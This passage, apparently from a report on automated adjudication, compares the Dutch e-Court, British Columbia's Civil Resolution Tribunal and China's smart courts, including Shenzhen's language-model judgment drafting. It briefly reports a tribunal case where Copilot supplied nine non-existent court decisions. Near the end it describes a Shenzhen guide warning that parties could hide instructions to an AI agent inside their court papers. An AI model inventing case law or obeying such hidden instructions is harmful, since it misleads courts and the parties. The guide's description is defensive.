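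Some of the evidence in e-Court's favour comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Netjes and Lodder take the seven steps from a 2015 article that Nakad co-wrote. They also cite it for the claims that nobody had ever proved one of e-Court's calculations wrong and that people copying data by hand had made mistakes. But a program can add up premiums correctly even if the customer has already paid them.

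GGN supplied the figures on customers' experience. Besides the 12% response rate, it reported only five complaints from people who didn't understand the process, out of 33,000 cases. Someone who doesn't understand a letter is unlikely to write in and complain about it, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that other debtors understood the process. GGN also reported that debtors contacted it sooner than in court cases and made three times as many payment arrangements. This result may matter more, because avoiding a ruling altogether could help a debtor more than a right to challenge one. It is plausible, since a month's notice gives people time to get in touch, but GGN earns money from collecting debts and so isn't an ideal source for it.

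Netjes and Lodder contrast the month's notice with the one week a debtor may get before a court hearing. The gap is smaller in Van Gelder's figures, since the study of 299 cases found an average of 22 days.

The suspicion that the courts were protecting their income has some basis. They handle about 400,000 undisputed debt claims a year, and the fees far exceed the estimated 12 euros that each judgment costs. The lawyer Matthijs Kaaks put the annual profit at 200 million euros, but the figures Netjes and Lodder quote suggest that this is too high. Even if every claimant paid 476 euros, the surplus would be about 186 million, and many paid only 119. Still, a financial motive does not make the criticism wrong, and the social counsellors received no income from court fees.

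### The test case

After the publicity in January, the courts became unwilling to give e-Court's rulings an exequatur. Netjes and Lodder say that judges wanted the Supreme Court to rule on the procedure before granting any more. Bauw gives a slightly different account, in which judges decided in April to put questions to the Supreme Court when the next request arrived, and e-Court responded by withdrawing all its requests. Companies had little use for rulings they could not enforce, and e-Court stopped operating.

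A Dutch judge can ask the Supreme Court to settle a point of law before deciding a case. Netjes and Lodder expected questions about whether rulings could be automated, whether the clause was valid, what reasons a ruling needed and how thoroughly a court should check it. They doubted that any Dutch court could answer impartially, because the judiciary openly opposed e-Court, and would have preferred the Court of Justice of the European Union to answer.

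In May 2018, Buitenweg proposed a motion in parliament to have judges withhold approval from digital rulings whose substance they had not checked. Buitenweg softened the wording after another MP objected that a government should not instruct judges. Dekker opposed the revised motion too, telling the Tweede Kamer that it was best to wait for the Supreme Court to answer questions already before it.

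The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018), published in October under the same title as the April letter, reports that e-Court had applied for an exequatur and asked the district court of Overijssel to refer questions to the Supreme Court. The ruling it submitted concerned a debt that e-Court's founder and her mother owed their health insurer. The founder was by then the director of the company that administered e-Court's cases.

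The judge refused both requests. The case was unsuitable for a referral because nothing showed that the arbitrator had been impartial and independent, and the arbitrator's ruling violated public policy and e-Court's own code of conduct. e-Court's choice of this case is hard to explain, since it had thousands of others involving strangers. Perhaps a willing debtor made the case quicker to arrange, but choosing it confirmed suspicions about e-Court's independence and left the questions about automation unanswered.

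In 2019, Netjes and Lodder wrote that e-Court was not operating and that they still expected a referral. It is unclear whether a later case reached the Supreme Court or whether e-Court resumed. The Netherlands had thousands of automated rulings on consumer debts, but by 2019 its highest court had not ruled on whether an arbitrator could lawfully leave the decision to a computer.

Insurers still had customers who didn't pay. In February 2018, the insurer CZ announced that it was looking for another form of affordable arbitration. In April, Dekker promised to look into a more accessible collection procedure within the state courts.

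### A judge and a debt counsellor

Some Dutch district courts now have a "resolution judge", who deals with unpaid bills in almost the opposite way. According to Rechtspraak, the judiciary's website, creditors such as health insurers, housing associations and energy suppliers can ask this judge to help them agree on a repayment plan with the debtor. The court invites the debtor by letter, email or WhatsApp to an informal hearing. A municipal debt counsellor also attends, helps work out what the debtor can realistically pay, and can follow up on any other debts.

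If the tenant's insurer used this procedure, she might mention at the hearing that she was also behind with the rent. There was no reason for e-Court's software to take this into account, since it would not affect whether she owed 600 euros, but it would greatly affect whether she could pay 100 euros a month. A ruling for the full amount plus costs, followed by a visit from the bailiff, could leave both the insurer and the landlord with less.

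From October 2016, a court in the north of the Netherlands tried out a judge whom people could approach with everyday disputes. Experiences were mostly positive, but the court stopped the pilot in 2018 to evaluate it, and other courts prepared their own versions. In June 2023, the minister was still reporting on such pilots to the Tweede Kamer in another *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023).

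Hearings of this kind take far more of people's time than e-Court's software did, and judges probably couldn't hold one for each of 400,000 undisputed debts. The hearings also depend on the debtor turning up. Someone who ignored GGN's letter may also ignore a WhatsApp message from the court, although an invitation to talk is less frightening than a summons. If the informal procedure isn't possible, the creditor can still go to the ordinary court, where a debtor who stays away will probably face a default judgment.

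The resolution judge also hears contested disputes, and decides them if the parties can't agree. Originally both sides had to agree to take part. In an experiment running from 2025 to the end of 2027, one side can start a case without the other's consent if it concerns no more than 5,000 euros or certain employment matters, such as unpaid wages. The courts want to find out whether the procedure still helps when only one side wants it. The tenant could probably use it to claim her deposit of 900 euros even if the landlord didn't agree to take part.

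## British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

Human members decide cases at the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, whereas software decided most cases at the Dutch e-Court in the name of a human arbitrator. Writers often mistakenly cite the tribunal as an example of AI adjudication. IRCAI's *Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, connects it with AI that schedules cases and transcribes speech. The mistake is easy to make because the tribunal works almost entirely online and claimants first use a program called the Solution Explorer, which the newspaper The Link described in 2017 as an "online expert system".

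The tribunal opened in July 2016 for disputes about condominiums, which the province calls strata property. In June 2017 it began taking small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. It had 18 full-time members and 94 other employees in March 2025, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The provincial cabinet appoints the members for terms of up to five years. Pay and benefits took up 83% of the tribunal's spending that year, which suggests that it relies mainly on people rather than automation.

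From June 2017, most claims of up to 5,000 dollars had to start at the tribunal rather than in an ordinary court, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Changes to Provincial Court Civil Jurisdiction and Procedures* (2017). The court would hear such a claim only in special circumstances, for instance if it granted a party an exemption or the tribunal refused to resolve the claim.

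### A dispute about a ceiling

Deposit disputes like the tenant's go to the province's Residential Tenancy Branch, but the tribunal handles many other kinds of everyday dispute. In *Amimer v. Mills*, summarised in the 2024/25 annual report, a homeowner hired a contractor to repair his ceiling. The contractor said he had finished the job and was still owed part of the price. The homeowner said the work was poor and made his own claim.

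A contractor in this position starts with the Solution Explorer, which is free and anonymous. He answers simple questions and gets legal information based on his answers, along with templates for writing to the homeowner. If he wants to apply to the tribunal, the Explorer selects the right application form. The Explorer is a rule-based system, and the tribunal's vice chairs review and approve its content. It does not assess whether the homeowner owes the money.

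People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in 2024/25, and only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some probably did, but others may have given up, used the tool twice or just been curious, and the tribunal can't easily follow up with anonymous users to find out.

The contractor then applies, usually online. In 2022 he would have paid a filing fee of 125 dollars and another 100 if the case needed a decision, according to HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022). People on low incomes can ask the tribunal to waive its fees. Staff check whether the tribunal can hear the claim. If they think it can't, the contractor can withdraw the claim for a refund or ask a tribunal member to decide. Once the claim is accepted, the homeowner receives a Dispute Notice and has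 to respond by a deadline. Responding online is free.

The two sides can next negotiate on a private online platform, where they have to reach any agreement themselves. If they can't, a human case manager tries to help them settle, in a stage called facilitation. When the parties agree, a tribunal member can turn their terms into an order that a court will enforce. In March 2025, the tribunal had about 8,000 open disputes and 25 case managers, up from 15 a year earlier.

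If facilitation fails, both sides upload their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member decides the case. Most hearings are entirely in writing, though the member can arrange one by video. In the ceiling case, each side uploaded an expert's report, but the homeowner hadn't let the contractor's expert into his home. The member accepted the homeowner's expert as neutral, found that the contractor had finished the work but done it badly, and ordered the contractor to reimburse the homeowner $3,000.

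The tribunal publishes its final decisions, except in most cases about intimate images. It does not collect the money, so the homeowner has to file the order with the Provincial Court, where it has the same force as the court's own judgments. Some participants have complained that the tribunal leaves enforcement to them.

### When the other side doesn't answer

If the homeowner had ignored the claim, the contractor could have asked for a default decision. A tribunal member makes these decisions too, so the province has no equivalent of Germany's computer-issued enforcement order. But the member generally assumes that a respondent who hasn't answered is liable. It is unclear how closely members look at the amount claimed, and a default decision may involve much less human judgment than the ceiling case did.

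In 2024/25, the tribunal made 1,009 default decisions and another 88 decisions because a party had broken its rules or ignored its directions. Most of both kinds were in small claims. Together, they ended 22% of small claims, down from 39% in 2018/19. The tribunal says it has worked to get more respondents to take part, and the fall suggests that some of the earlier failures to respond were avoidable.

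A respondent can ask the tribunal to cancel a default decision. In 2024/25, members ruled on 83 requests to cancel default or non-compliance decisions and granted 73. Four years earlier, they had granted 48 out of 129, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2022/2023 Annual Report*. They generally grant a request because the respondent never received the Dispute Notice. The tribunal's rules for delivering documents are looser than the courts', which makes it easier to bring a claim but also makes it easier for a respondent to lose without knowing about it. Other respondents who never received the notice may not have asked for a cancellation, so the number who didn't receive it is probably higher than 73.

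### An online queue

The tribunal received 8,806 applications in 2024/25, 13% more than the year before, and 5,737 of them were small claims. It closed 6,928 disputes, including 4,715 small claims. Of those small claims, 47% ended in withdrawal or agreement, 23% needed a final decision from a tribunal member, and 22% ended in default or non-compliance decisions. The tribunal refused to accept or resolve the rest.

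It counts withdrawals and agreements together because people often withdraw a claim after settling it. But a claimant might also withdraw after getting tired of waiting. Monthly figures from the Civil Resolution Tribunal for mid-2026 list 232 withdrawn small claims and only 22 recorded as resolved by agreement. The figures don't show how many of the 232 claimants got anything.

Small claims that closed in 2024/25 took 250 days on average, with a median of 198. The average for all types of dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 in 2024/25, which the tribunal blames on growing demand and a limited budget. (It originally reported the 2022/23 average as 108 days, so older figures may not be comparable.) Putting the forms, messages and evidence online has not removed the delay that advocates of machine rulings want to cure, because the tribunal still needs people to manage and decide the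 cases and doesn't have enough staff and adjudicators to do so.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT* gives running totals up to March 2026. Compared with the previous annual report, they imply that the tribunal closed about 7,630 disputes in 2025/26, 10% more than the year before. Members made about 2,155 final decisions, roughly 35% more. Both figures rose despite a staff strike from 22 September to 27 October 2025. The Civil Resolution Tribunal (2025) reported that closures that October were about 55% below the usual level.

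Even so, the backlog of open small claims grew from 4,589 in March 2025 to 6,735 by mid-2026. More claims may follow because the province's Court of Appeal has ruled that airline passengers can bring contractual claims for flight-disruption compensation to the tribunal (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). Passengers can also assign their claims to third parties, which could attract companies that collect large numbers of claims, much as debt buyers do in other courts.

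In 2024/25 the tribunal spent an average of 2,109 dollars on each dispute it closed, and its fees covered about 4% of its costs. Small claims generally cost less than this average, which includes complicated condominium and accident cases, but the tribunal can't say how much less. On a claim for 1,000 dollars, the public may still spend more on the procedure than the amount in dispute. A government could find machine rulings tempting for that reason, although it might also decide that a reliable way to settle small disputes is worth the subsidy.

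### Satisfied users, or a few of them

In the tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 80% of participants thought it had treated them fairly, and 75% would recommend it to others. Only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in a timely manner, down from 67% two years before.

These results come from 487 completed surveys out of about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4%. People who had made claims completed 71% of the surveys, and people defending against claims completed only 20%. In cases that go to a final decision, the tribunal sends the invitation while it is preparing the case, before the parties know who has won, so a party could rate the procedure as fair and then lose.

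The monthly results come from even fewer people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for June had 41 responses, so four people could change a result by about 10 percentage points. The tribunal reported that satisfaction remained strong in most areas. One participant complained that the whole process was "closing in on 2 years".

### The end of the new trial

Until 2022, a party who disagreed with a small claims decision could make it unenforceable by filing an objection. According to earlier guidance from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the party had to pay a fee and file a notice within 28 days of receiving the decision. The tribunal couldn't issue an order until that deadline had passed. After an objection, anyone who still wanted to pursue the claim had to take it to the Provincial Court.

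The court held a new trial, and the judge learned of the tribunal's decision only at the end, so the judge could not lean towards it while hearing the case. A court hearing appeals from machine rulings could likewise keep the machine's ruling from the judge until the end.

Objecting carried financial risk. The other side could ask the court to make the objector pay a deposit of up to the amount the tribunal had awarded, plus security for legal costs. If the objector had ignored the original claim, the court had to order a deposit or security on request, with some exceptions. An objector who did worse in court than at the tribunal could also face a penalty of up to 20% of the tribunal's order. For the contractor, that would have been up to 600 dollars on top of the 3,000.

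In 2021/22, the last full year of the scheme, tribunal members made 892 final decisions in small claims, and people still filed 110 objections, a rate of about 12%. The rate was 14% the year before. Both rates may be slightly too high if they include objections to default decisions, which the tribunal doesn't count as final decisions. The 6% rate for 2022/23 in that year's annual report isn't comparable, because it divides a few months of objections by a full year of decisions. The overturn rate is unknown because the tribunal's figures don't show how many objectors went on to a trial or won there.

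In March 2022 the government proposed abolishing objections through the *Attorney General Statutes Amendment Act, 2022*, which passed third reading on 29 March (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2022). Parties could still object to decisions that took effect before 1 July 2022. For later decisions, their only route to a court was judicial review, in which a judge checks the decision without deciding the dispute again.

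The notes accompanying the bill describe this change but give no reason for it. When the government introduced the bill, the Civil Resolution Tribunal (2022) pointed out that judicial review already applied in all its other areas, so consistency may have been one motive. *B.C. proposes amendments to small claims, child support legislation* (Burns, 2022) quotes Scott Stanley, a lawyer who thought the move "probably makes good sense". Stanley would have preferred an appeal, and thought that tribunals give people less access to fundamental justice than courts do. But he admitted that lawyers could hardly complain when they had been so reluctant to represent people affordably in small claims.

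### What judicial review gave the contractor

The tribunal decided the ceiling case in December 2023, too late for the contractor to object. He applied for judicial review in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's superior trial court. He complained, among other things, that his expert had never seen the ceiling. The judge noted that the contractor hadn't asked the tribunal to order an inspection, and held that the tribunal had no duty to order one on its own initiative. The judge also found that the tribunal's assessment of the homeowner's report was not "substantively unreasonable", and dismissed the case.

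Under the old rules, the contractor could have had a new trial and might have requested an inspection before it. A person without a lawyer can easily fail to make such a request the first time, and on judicial review the contractor's failure to do so counted against him.

In condominium cases, the court has asked whether a decision was "patently unreasonable", a deferential standard that judges have also applied to tenancy decisions. The summary of the ceiling case doesn't use that phrase, but the judge showed similar restraint. The court can be stricter about procedure. In a 2024 condominium case, it set aside a decision because the tribunal hadn't given enough thought to holding an oral hearing, which may be necessary even if neither party asks for one. The judge considered this especially important because the law generally requires people to represent themselves at the tribunal. A year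 earlier, in *Downing*, the Court of Appeal had accepted the tribunal's choice not to hold an oral hearing in another condominium dispute.

Reviews can also change the result, though in one case this took two rounds in court. A condominium association objected to an inflatable hot tub on a rooftop balcony, where its rules allowed patio furniture. The tribunal decided that the hot tub was furniture, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court of Appeal disagreed and substituted its own decision.

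Few people with small claims apply for judicial review. They filed 12 applications in 2022/23, 17 in 2023/24 and 18 in 2024/25. Tribunal members made 1,081 final small claims decisions in 2024/25, so fewer than 2% led to an application. The rate of objections had been about seven times as high.

People had probably not suddenly become so much happier with the decisions. Judicial review is harder to use and offers less. The law firm Pushor Mitchell warns in *I Want To Dispute A Civil Resolution Tribunal Decision* that the process gets much more complicated for someone who disagrees with the tribunal. The Link reported in 2017 that even a half-day trial in the Supreme Court cost tens of thousands of dollars. A review based on documents may cost less than a trial with witnesses, but it could easily cost more than the $3,000 the contractor was trying to avoid paying.

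Some of the missing challenges may have had little merit. An objection stopped enforcement, so some people may have objected only to delay payment, despite the risk of a deposit and a penalty. Without the results of the Provincial Court trials, nobody can tell how many objectors the tribunal had wronged. But the change gives an unusually clear comparison, because the tribunal kept deciding the same kinds of small claims while it became harder to get a case before a judge.

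### The challenge over car accidents

In April 2019 the province gave the tribunal power over many claims for injuries in car accidents, as part of a package of reforms, according to the law firm Harper Grey. The tribunal could decide whether an injury was "minor", determine who was liable and award damages of up to 50,000 dollars, ten times its limit for small claims. The Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia challenged these powers.

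The association won at first. In March 2021, Chief Justice Hinkson of the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared parts of the scheme unconstitutional. Canada's constitution protects the role of its superior courts, and the judge found that these courts were responsible for such claims when Canada was formed in 1867. Giving the claims to the tribunal effectively took them away from the courts.

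The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in May 2022. It assessed the history differently, considered the legislation's social aims, and found that the Supreme Court of British Columbia still had a significant role in injury and accident claims. In December 2022, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

Some injured people had put their cases on hold until the challenge was over. Applications about motor vehicle injuries then rose from 210 in 2021/22 to 1,385 in 2022/23. The number of people involved was smaller than the number of applications, because the tribunal divides one person's application into separate claims about the type of injury, the damages and the accident benefits.

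The courts were deciding whether tribunal members could do work that had belonged to judges, and did not have to consider whether a province could give that work to a machine. The appeal court's reasoning suggests that, if a province tried this, the superior courts' remaining role would matter, so removing every route to a human judge would be risky.

### Rules for chatbots

The tribunal's published policy on generative AI, *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, applies to the parties. The tribunal tells them not to rely on tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for legal information or reasoning. It doesn't ban the tools, but participants must not cite invented cases or legislation or submit fake evidence, including evidence that an AI tool has created or altered. Giving the tribunal false or misleading information is an offence. If a party's AI-generated material wastes time, a tribunal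 member can order that party to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate them for their time.

Members have already dealt with such material. In a dispute about an unapproved loft in a condominium, the owners cited 10 court decisions and gave a "Conversation with Copilot" as their source. In February 2025, tribunal member Peter Mennie found that nine of the 10 did not exist, according to CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI-generated*. The legal website Slaw describes another case, in which a party offered ChatGPT's opinion on testing water lines. The adjudicator rejected it because the tribunal's rules require expert evidence to come from a person.

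In a 2026 comparison, Law360 Canada found that about two-thirds of Canadian courts and tribunals had no AI policy. It counted the Civil Resolution Tribunal among six that prohibit some uses of AI.

The tribunal seems to have no published policy on whether its members and staff may use AI, for example to summarise evidence or draft a decision. There is no sign that members do so, but with more than 9,000 open disputes the tribunal has a reason to consider it. If the tribunal did use AI this way, the parties would need to know, because they couldn't tell from a member's name on a decision how much of the work a person had done.

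## China's smart courts

Chinese courts openly use software to run hearings, check judges' decisions and draft judgments, in a programme that officials call "smart courts". In the systems that the courts have described, a human judge still has to decide the case and sign the judgment, so these are forms of human sign-off rather than machine rulings. Reports abroad have nonetheless sometimes described China as a country with AI judges. The losing party in a small claim has no ordinary appeal from the judge's decision.

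### Courts on a screen

China opened its first internet court in Hangzhou in August 2017, and two more in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear disputes that arise online, for example over internet purchases or copyright. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the three courts handled 70,635 cases in 2023, with 98% of filings online and more than 99% of hearings held remotely. That is a small number compared with the more than 37 million cases Chinese courts now take in each year.

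Holding hearings by video call did not replace Hangzhou's judges. The idea that they had been replaced probably comes partly from a 2019 demonstration for journalists. Oneindia's *China's digital courts with AI judges and verdicts via chat app* describes an on-screen figure in a black robe, sitting under the national emblem, that asked in a pre-trial meeting whether the defendant objected to the other side's evidence. A clerk could have read that kind of question from a list, and the figure did not rule on anything.

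### Software that checks the judge

Most Chinese judges work in ordinary courts, where software compares their decisions with earlier ones. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes this system using fieldwork and court documents. Before ruling, judges must search for similar cases, and the system selects which ones they see. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar.

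Another tool checks the draft judgment. Suppose a bank sues a woman in Shenzhen over 40,000 yuan of credit card debt, and she says it charged her too much interest. If the judge's draft gives her a bigger reduction than courts usually allow, the software issues a deviation alert. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft unchanged must justify it to the court's leadership before proceeding.

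Shanghai's courts have used automatic warnings about flaws in cases since 2023. *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender from the city's High People's Court, invites companies to extend the software from supervising judges to assisting them. The extended software would extract the key points in a given type of dispute, and the judge could edit them.

Shanghai's better-known "206" system is for criminal cases. It checks the evidence and suggests a range of sentences, according to the University of Oxford's *China AI Justice Atlas*. The *Atlas* describes training in AI tools for criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic. Other tools deal with a single type of evidence. In copyright disputes, a court in Keqiao, a textile district in Zhejiang province, uses software to compare fabric patterns against a database of more than 103,000 registered works.

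All of these tools leave the ruling to the judge, but they can still influence it, especially when a judge who ignores an alert has to explain the decision to a superior.

### Ten borrowers in under an hour

Loan disputes are an obvious place to automate more of the work because there are so many and they are often similar. Chinese courts finished 4.79 million first-instance loan cases in 2025, more than any other kind of civil dispute, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report (最高人民法院, 2026).

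Zhejiang launched Phoenix, a system for banks' loan claims, in September 2019. The newspaper reporter 陈 (2021) describes its third version. A dispute can first go to an online mediation service. If it becomes a court case, the parties log in and verify their identities, and an assistant called Xiao Zhi prompts them when it is time to answer the claim, present evidence and comment on the other side's evidence. They can do this at different times, for instance after work. A judge presides over the hearing. After the judgment, the software helps check whether the court can open an enforcement case.

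At the launch, Judge Wang Zhi heard ten cases together in less than an hour, which the court compared with ten separate hearings over two days. The same bank had brought all ten cases, and the facts were simple. An average of under six minutes per case may be enough for borrowers who admit the debt, but someone with an unusual defence would be at a disadvantage in a hearing designed for ten people with the same problem.

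Phoenix is also reputed to draft judgments. 陈 doesn't explain who or what wrote the ten judgments, or how the judge checked them, so the reported time saving concerns hearings. Zhejiang's High People's Court later announced that financial cases had taken an average of 49 days at first instance in 2023, less than the year before. But 陈 and 王 (2024) also report that new cases fell by 11.5%, to 159,900, which would have shortened the wait even without software.

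A program that read only a loan's amount, interest rate and repayment date could mistake a more complicated case for an ordinary loan. In one case published by the High Court, a borrower named Cai took 100,000 yuan from a small-loan company for one month at 1.2% interest. The lender signed a notice transferring the debt to a consulting firm on the same day. The court presented the case as an example of a lending business disguised as debt transfers.

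### How Shenzhen drafts a judgment

In June 2024, Shenzhen introduced a more ambitious system based on large language models. It supports a case from filing to the written judgment, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

In the credit card case, the software would process the bank's claim, analyse the file and identify the main issues. At the hearing, it would record what the woman and the bank said and flag anything unclear. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told the state news agency Xinhua that the software had found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates in one complex case. She asked about them and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing. If the software reliably finds such inconsistencies, a borrower could benefit from a check that Germany's automated payment orders lack.

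*How do judges use large language models* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes Shenzhen's court as arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write its opinions. The study found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. For example, the judge might decide that a woman owes 34,000 of the 40,000 yuan claimed and have the model explain why. The draft follows the Supreme People's Court's templates, and the software proofreads it. The judge must review the text, change it where necessary and take responsibility for the ruling.

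This order of work has an advantage over that of the Los Angeles tool for default judgments, which makes its recommendations before a person decides. A judge who has already made up her mind has less reason to defer to the machine. In practice, her decision is not fully separate from the software, because it has picked out the issues and the relevant precedents before she decides.

Letting a model supply good reasons for whatever a judge has decided is also risky. Judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they try to write it down and can't make the argument work, but a model may make a bad argument sound convincing. Liu and Li suggest that the arrangement could reinforce judges' existing beliefs, although their experiment with judges produced mixed evidence.

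### Three cases a day

Nearly all the figures on Shenzhen's system come from the court that built it. In 2024 it reported that preparing a document took less than five minutes instead of an hour, and that judges had used the system in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. From July to September that year, the courts finished 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than a year earlier. The average civil or commercial judge finished 49 cases a month, an increase of 48.5%. Cases per judge rose much more than total cases, which suggests that fewer judges were sharing the work or that the court had changed how it counted them.

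The results for 2025 look even better. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports the court's announcement that each judge handled an average of 744 cases, 249 more than in 2024. The average for Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, was 483. Shenzhen's average was close to that in 2024, so the rise is probably real.

The software's contribution to this increase is harder to establish. The system was already running for half of 2024, which makes that year a poor baseline. The number of cases finished by courts across China also rose by 8.9% in 2025, so some of Shenzhen's increase may have had other causes. Counting finished cases also doesn't measure how many of the rulings were right. That would require comparing how often higher courts changed judgments the model had helped to write with how often they changed similar judgments written without it.

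A judge who handles 744 cases in about 250 working days a year has three a day, which leaves less than three hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing and check the draft. In 2024 the judge would have had about four hours. If the model saves 55 minutes of typing per case, that accounts for much of the reduction, and judges may be reading as carefully as before. If it saves less, more of the reduction must have come from other parts of the work.

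Other courts are also adopting AI. Shenzhen's system will expand to dozens more cities. Hainan's courts have their own drafting system, and the University of Oxford also records reported time savings from it. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) says that the Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, its first proprietary legal language model, in November 2024.

### The rule that the judge decides

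The main national rule is in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy document for all Chinese courts issued in December 2022. Under Article 5, AI may not replace the judge in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and whoever decides the case is accountable. Users can refuse the software's help or stop using it at any time.

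The same document encourages courts to develop software that drafts documents, recommends similar cases and warns of departures from the usual standards. It does not limit how much of a judgment the machine may write, or expressly require judges to tell the parties that a machine wrote any of it. Lawyers may have less freedom in this respect, since the Xiamen Maritime Court ruled in 2025 that they had to disclose their use of AI in full.

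China has since expanded its plans for court technology while still limiting AI to an assisting role. In 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "digital courts" and a single national platform on which every court would handle its cases. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that courts should develop AI for trials steadily and prudently. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that he also reaffirmed that AI's role is to assist and said that only judges could bear judicial responsibility.

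The Supreme People's Court released another set of opinions on 7 September 2026. The Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on the court's work, describes it as the court's first policy document devoted to disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the 24 provisions mainly concern who is liable when AI causes harm, for example through a deepfake or a false statement about someone, but also cover the use of AI in court proceedings.

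The most detailed restrictions are local. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026) is a guide drafted for a joint group from Shenzhen's court and three research institutions. It covers AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Liu (刘) also co-wrote the study of how Shenzhen's judges use the language model.

The guide warns that a judge could tell an agent to "generate the judgment" and leave it to assess the evidence and find the facts, which would in effect create an "automated adjudication chain". To prevent this, the software must block requests for one-click conclusions, and a person must confirm every key decision. Courts should also not normally feed the parties' papers straight into an agent, because a party could hide instructions to the AI in them, even inside an image.

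These precautions are sensible, and the court deserves credit for helping to write them. But other cities can adopt the software without the guide. A compulsory confirmation also proves only that the judge clicked on it.

### What it costs to disagree

Article 5 leaves a judge free to disagree with the software in the credit card case, but it gives her no extra time to do so. She has to write a different draft, answer the deviation alert and perhaps persuade a superior, with two more cases to finish that day. She avoids this extra work if she accepts the usual result.

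Luo argues that these pressures amount to a presumption against independent reasoning. In one court in Jiangsu province, where a platform could draft everything from the facts to the verdict, judges called the work "multiple-choice justice". They had little room to add their own views before the judgment was final. Luo also describes judges who start from a recommended outcome and look for precedents to justify it. This is worse than Shenzhen's arrangement, where the judge decides before the model writes the reasons.

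Court leaders were already supervising judges closely. In 2025 they reviewed 14.163 million cases, equivalent to 39% of those the courts finished. The national platform is meant to extend this supervision to every stage of every case. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026) describes both the reviews and the platform as priorities of Zhang Jun, who distinguishes the reviews from the older practice of administrative approval for judgments.

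The courts also treat low rates of appeal and retrial as signs of quality. A judge can keep these rates down by deciding well and explaining the decision to the loser. But if higher courts expect rulings to match earlier ones, the safest way to avoid being overturned is to follow the software's suggestion.

Luo's brief account doesn't give the number of judges interviewed or how often they gave in to an alert, so it doesn't show that most judges follow the software. Courts could settle the question by publishing how many alerts judges override and how much of each draft they change. Shenzhen's court president, Zhao Juhua, says the court's system makes the whole process traceable, so the court probably has at least some of this information.

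Li Bin, a lawyer in Beijing, has the more practical worry that judges will read the AI's summary instead of the file. Li told Caixin that judges need to review case details themselves and that the courts should have detailed rules on using AI. If the summary left out the woman's complaint about interest, a judge could carefully check the draft against the summary and still miss her only defence.

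### The case for checking judges

The woman with the credit card might reasonably prefer a judge whose software flags unusual rulings. Two borrowers with the same contract and the same debt should owe the same interest, even if different courts hear their cases. Few people would call it judicial independence if one paid more because her judge had not heard of a recent decision.

The Supreme People's Court has worked hard to make rulings consistent. Its database contains more than 5,300 cases as models for judges, and an internal service has answered about 890,000 of their legal questions. In *论数字法院*, 贾 (2024) argues for going further, with continuous quality checks and automatic risk warnings, provided that the judge's role does not change. 贾 headed Shanghai's High People's Court, so he was also defending his own programme.

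Speed matters too, since a borrower who is right about the interest benefits from getting a ruling in weeks rather than months. And a busy judge may be just as busy without a drafting tool.

The strongest argument for the alerts may be that they make it harder to fix a case locally. Chinese courts have long had trouble with local officials who protect local companies. The 2026 work report describes a court striking down a local arrangement that gave one company the exclusive right to operate shared electric bikes. A judge who favours such a company could receive an alert, and a higher court using the same platform could see that the ruling was unusual. Corruption is also a concern. In 2025 the authorities disciplined 995 local court staff for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement.

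But the alert doesn't show whether a judge departed from the usual result because of a bribe or because the case was different. Its value depends on who reads the judge's explanation. Court leaders can use the alert to resist pressure from a local official or to impose their own preferences. For this reason, Luo regards the reforms as political projects through which the Party seeks to limit judges' discretion in routine cases as well as sensitive ones.

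### Appeals, except in small claims

A party who loses an ordinary civil case in China can appeal to the next higher court within 15 days of receiving the judgment. Under the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the higher court examines the facts and law relevant to the appeal and can change the result or send the case back. It normally holds a hearing, but may skip it if there are no new facts, evidence or reasons. The appeal is much broader than judicial review but somewhat narrower than a rehearing, because it covers only the points raised. The appeal judgment is final.

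Article 165 rules out appeals in small claims, which are simple money disputes worth less than half the province's average annual wage, where the facts are clear and the parties have no major disagreement. For claims worth between half and twice that wage, both sides can agree to use the same procedure and give up the right to appeal.

In Guangdong the lower limit was 62,458 yuan in early 2025, or roughly 8,000 euros, according to *小额诉讼告知书* (2025), a notice from 东莞市第三人民法院 to people bringing small claims. The notice lists bank card, loan and rental disputes among the suitable cases. So the woman who owes 40,000 yuan could not appeal, even if she thought the judge had approved a draft without reading it. A tenant claiming back a deposit of 900 euros probably could not appeal either.

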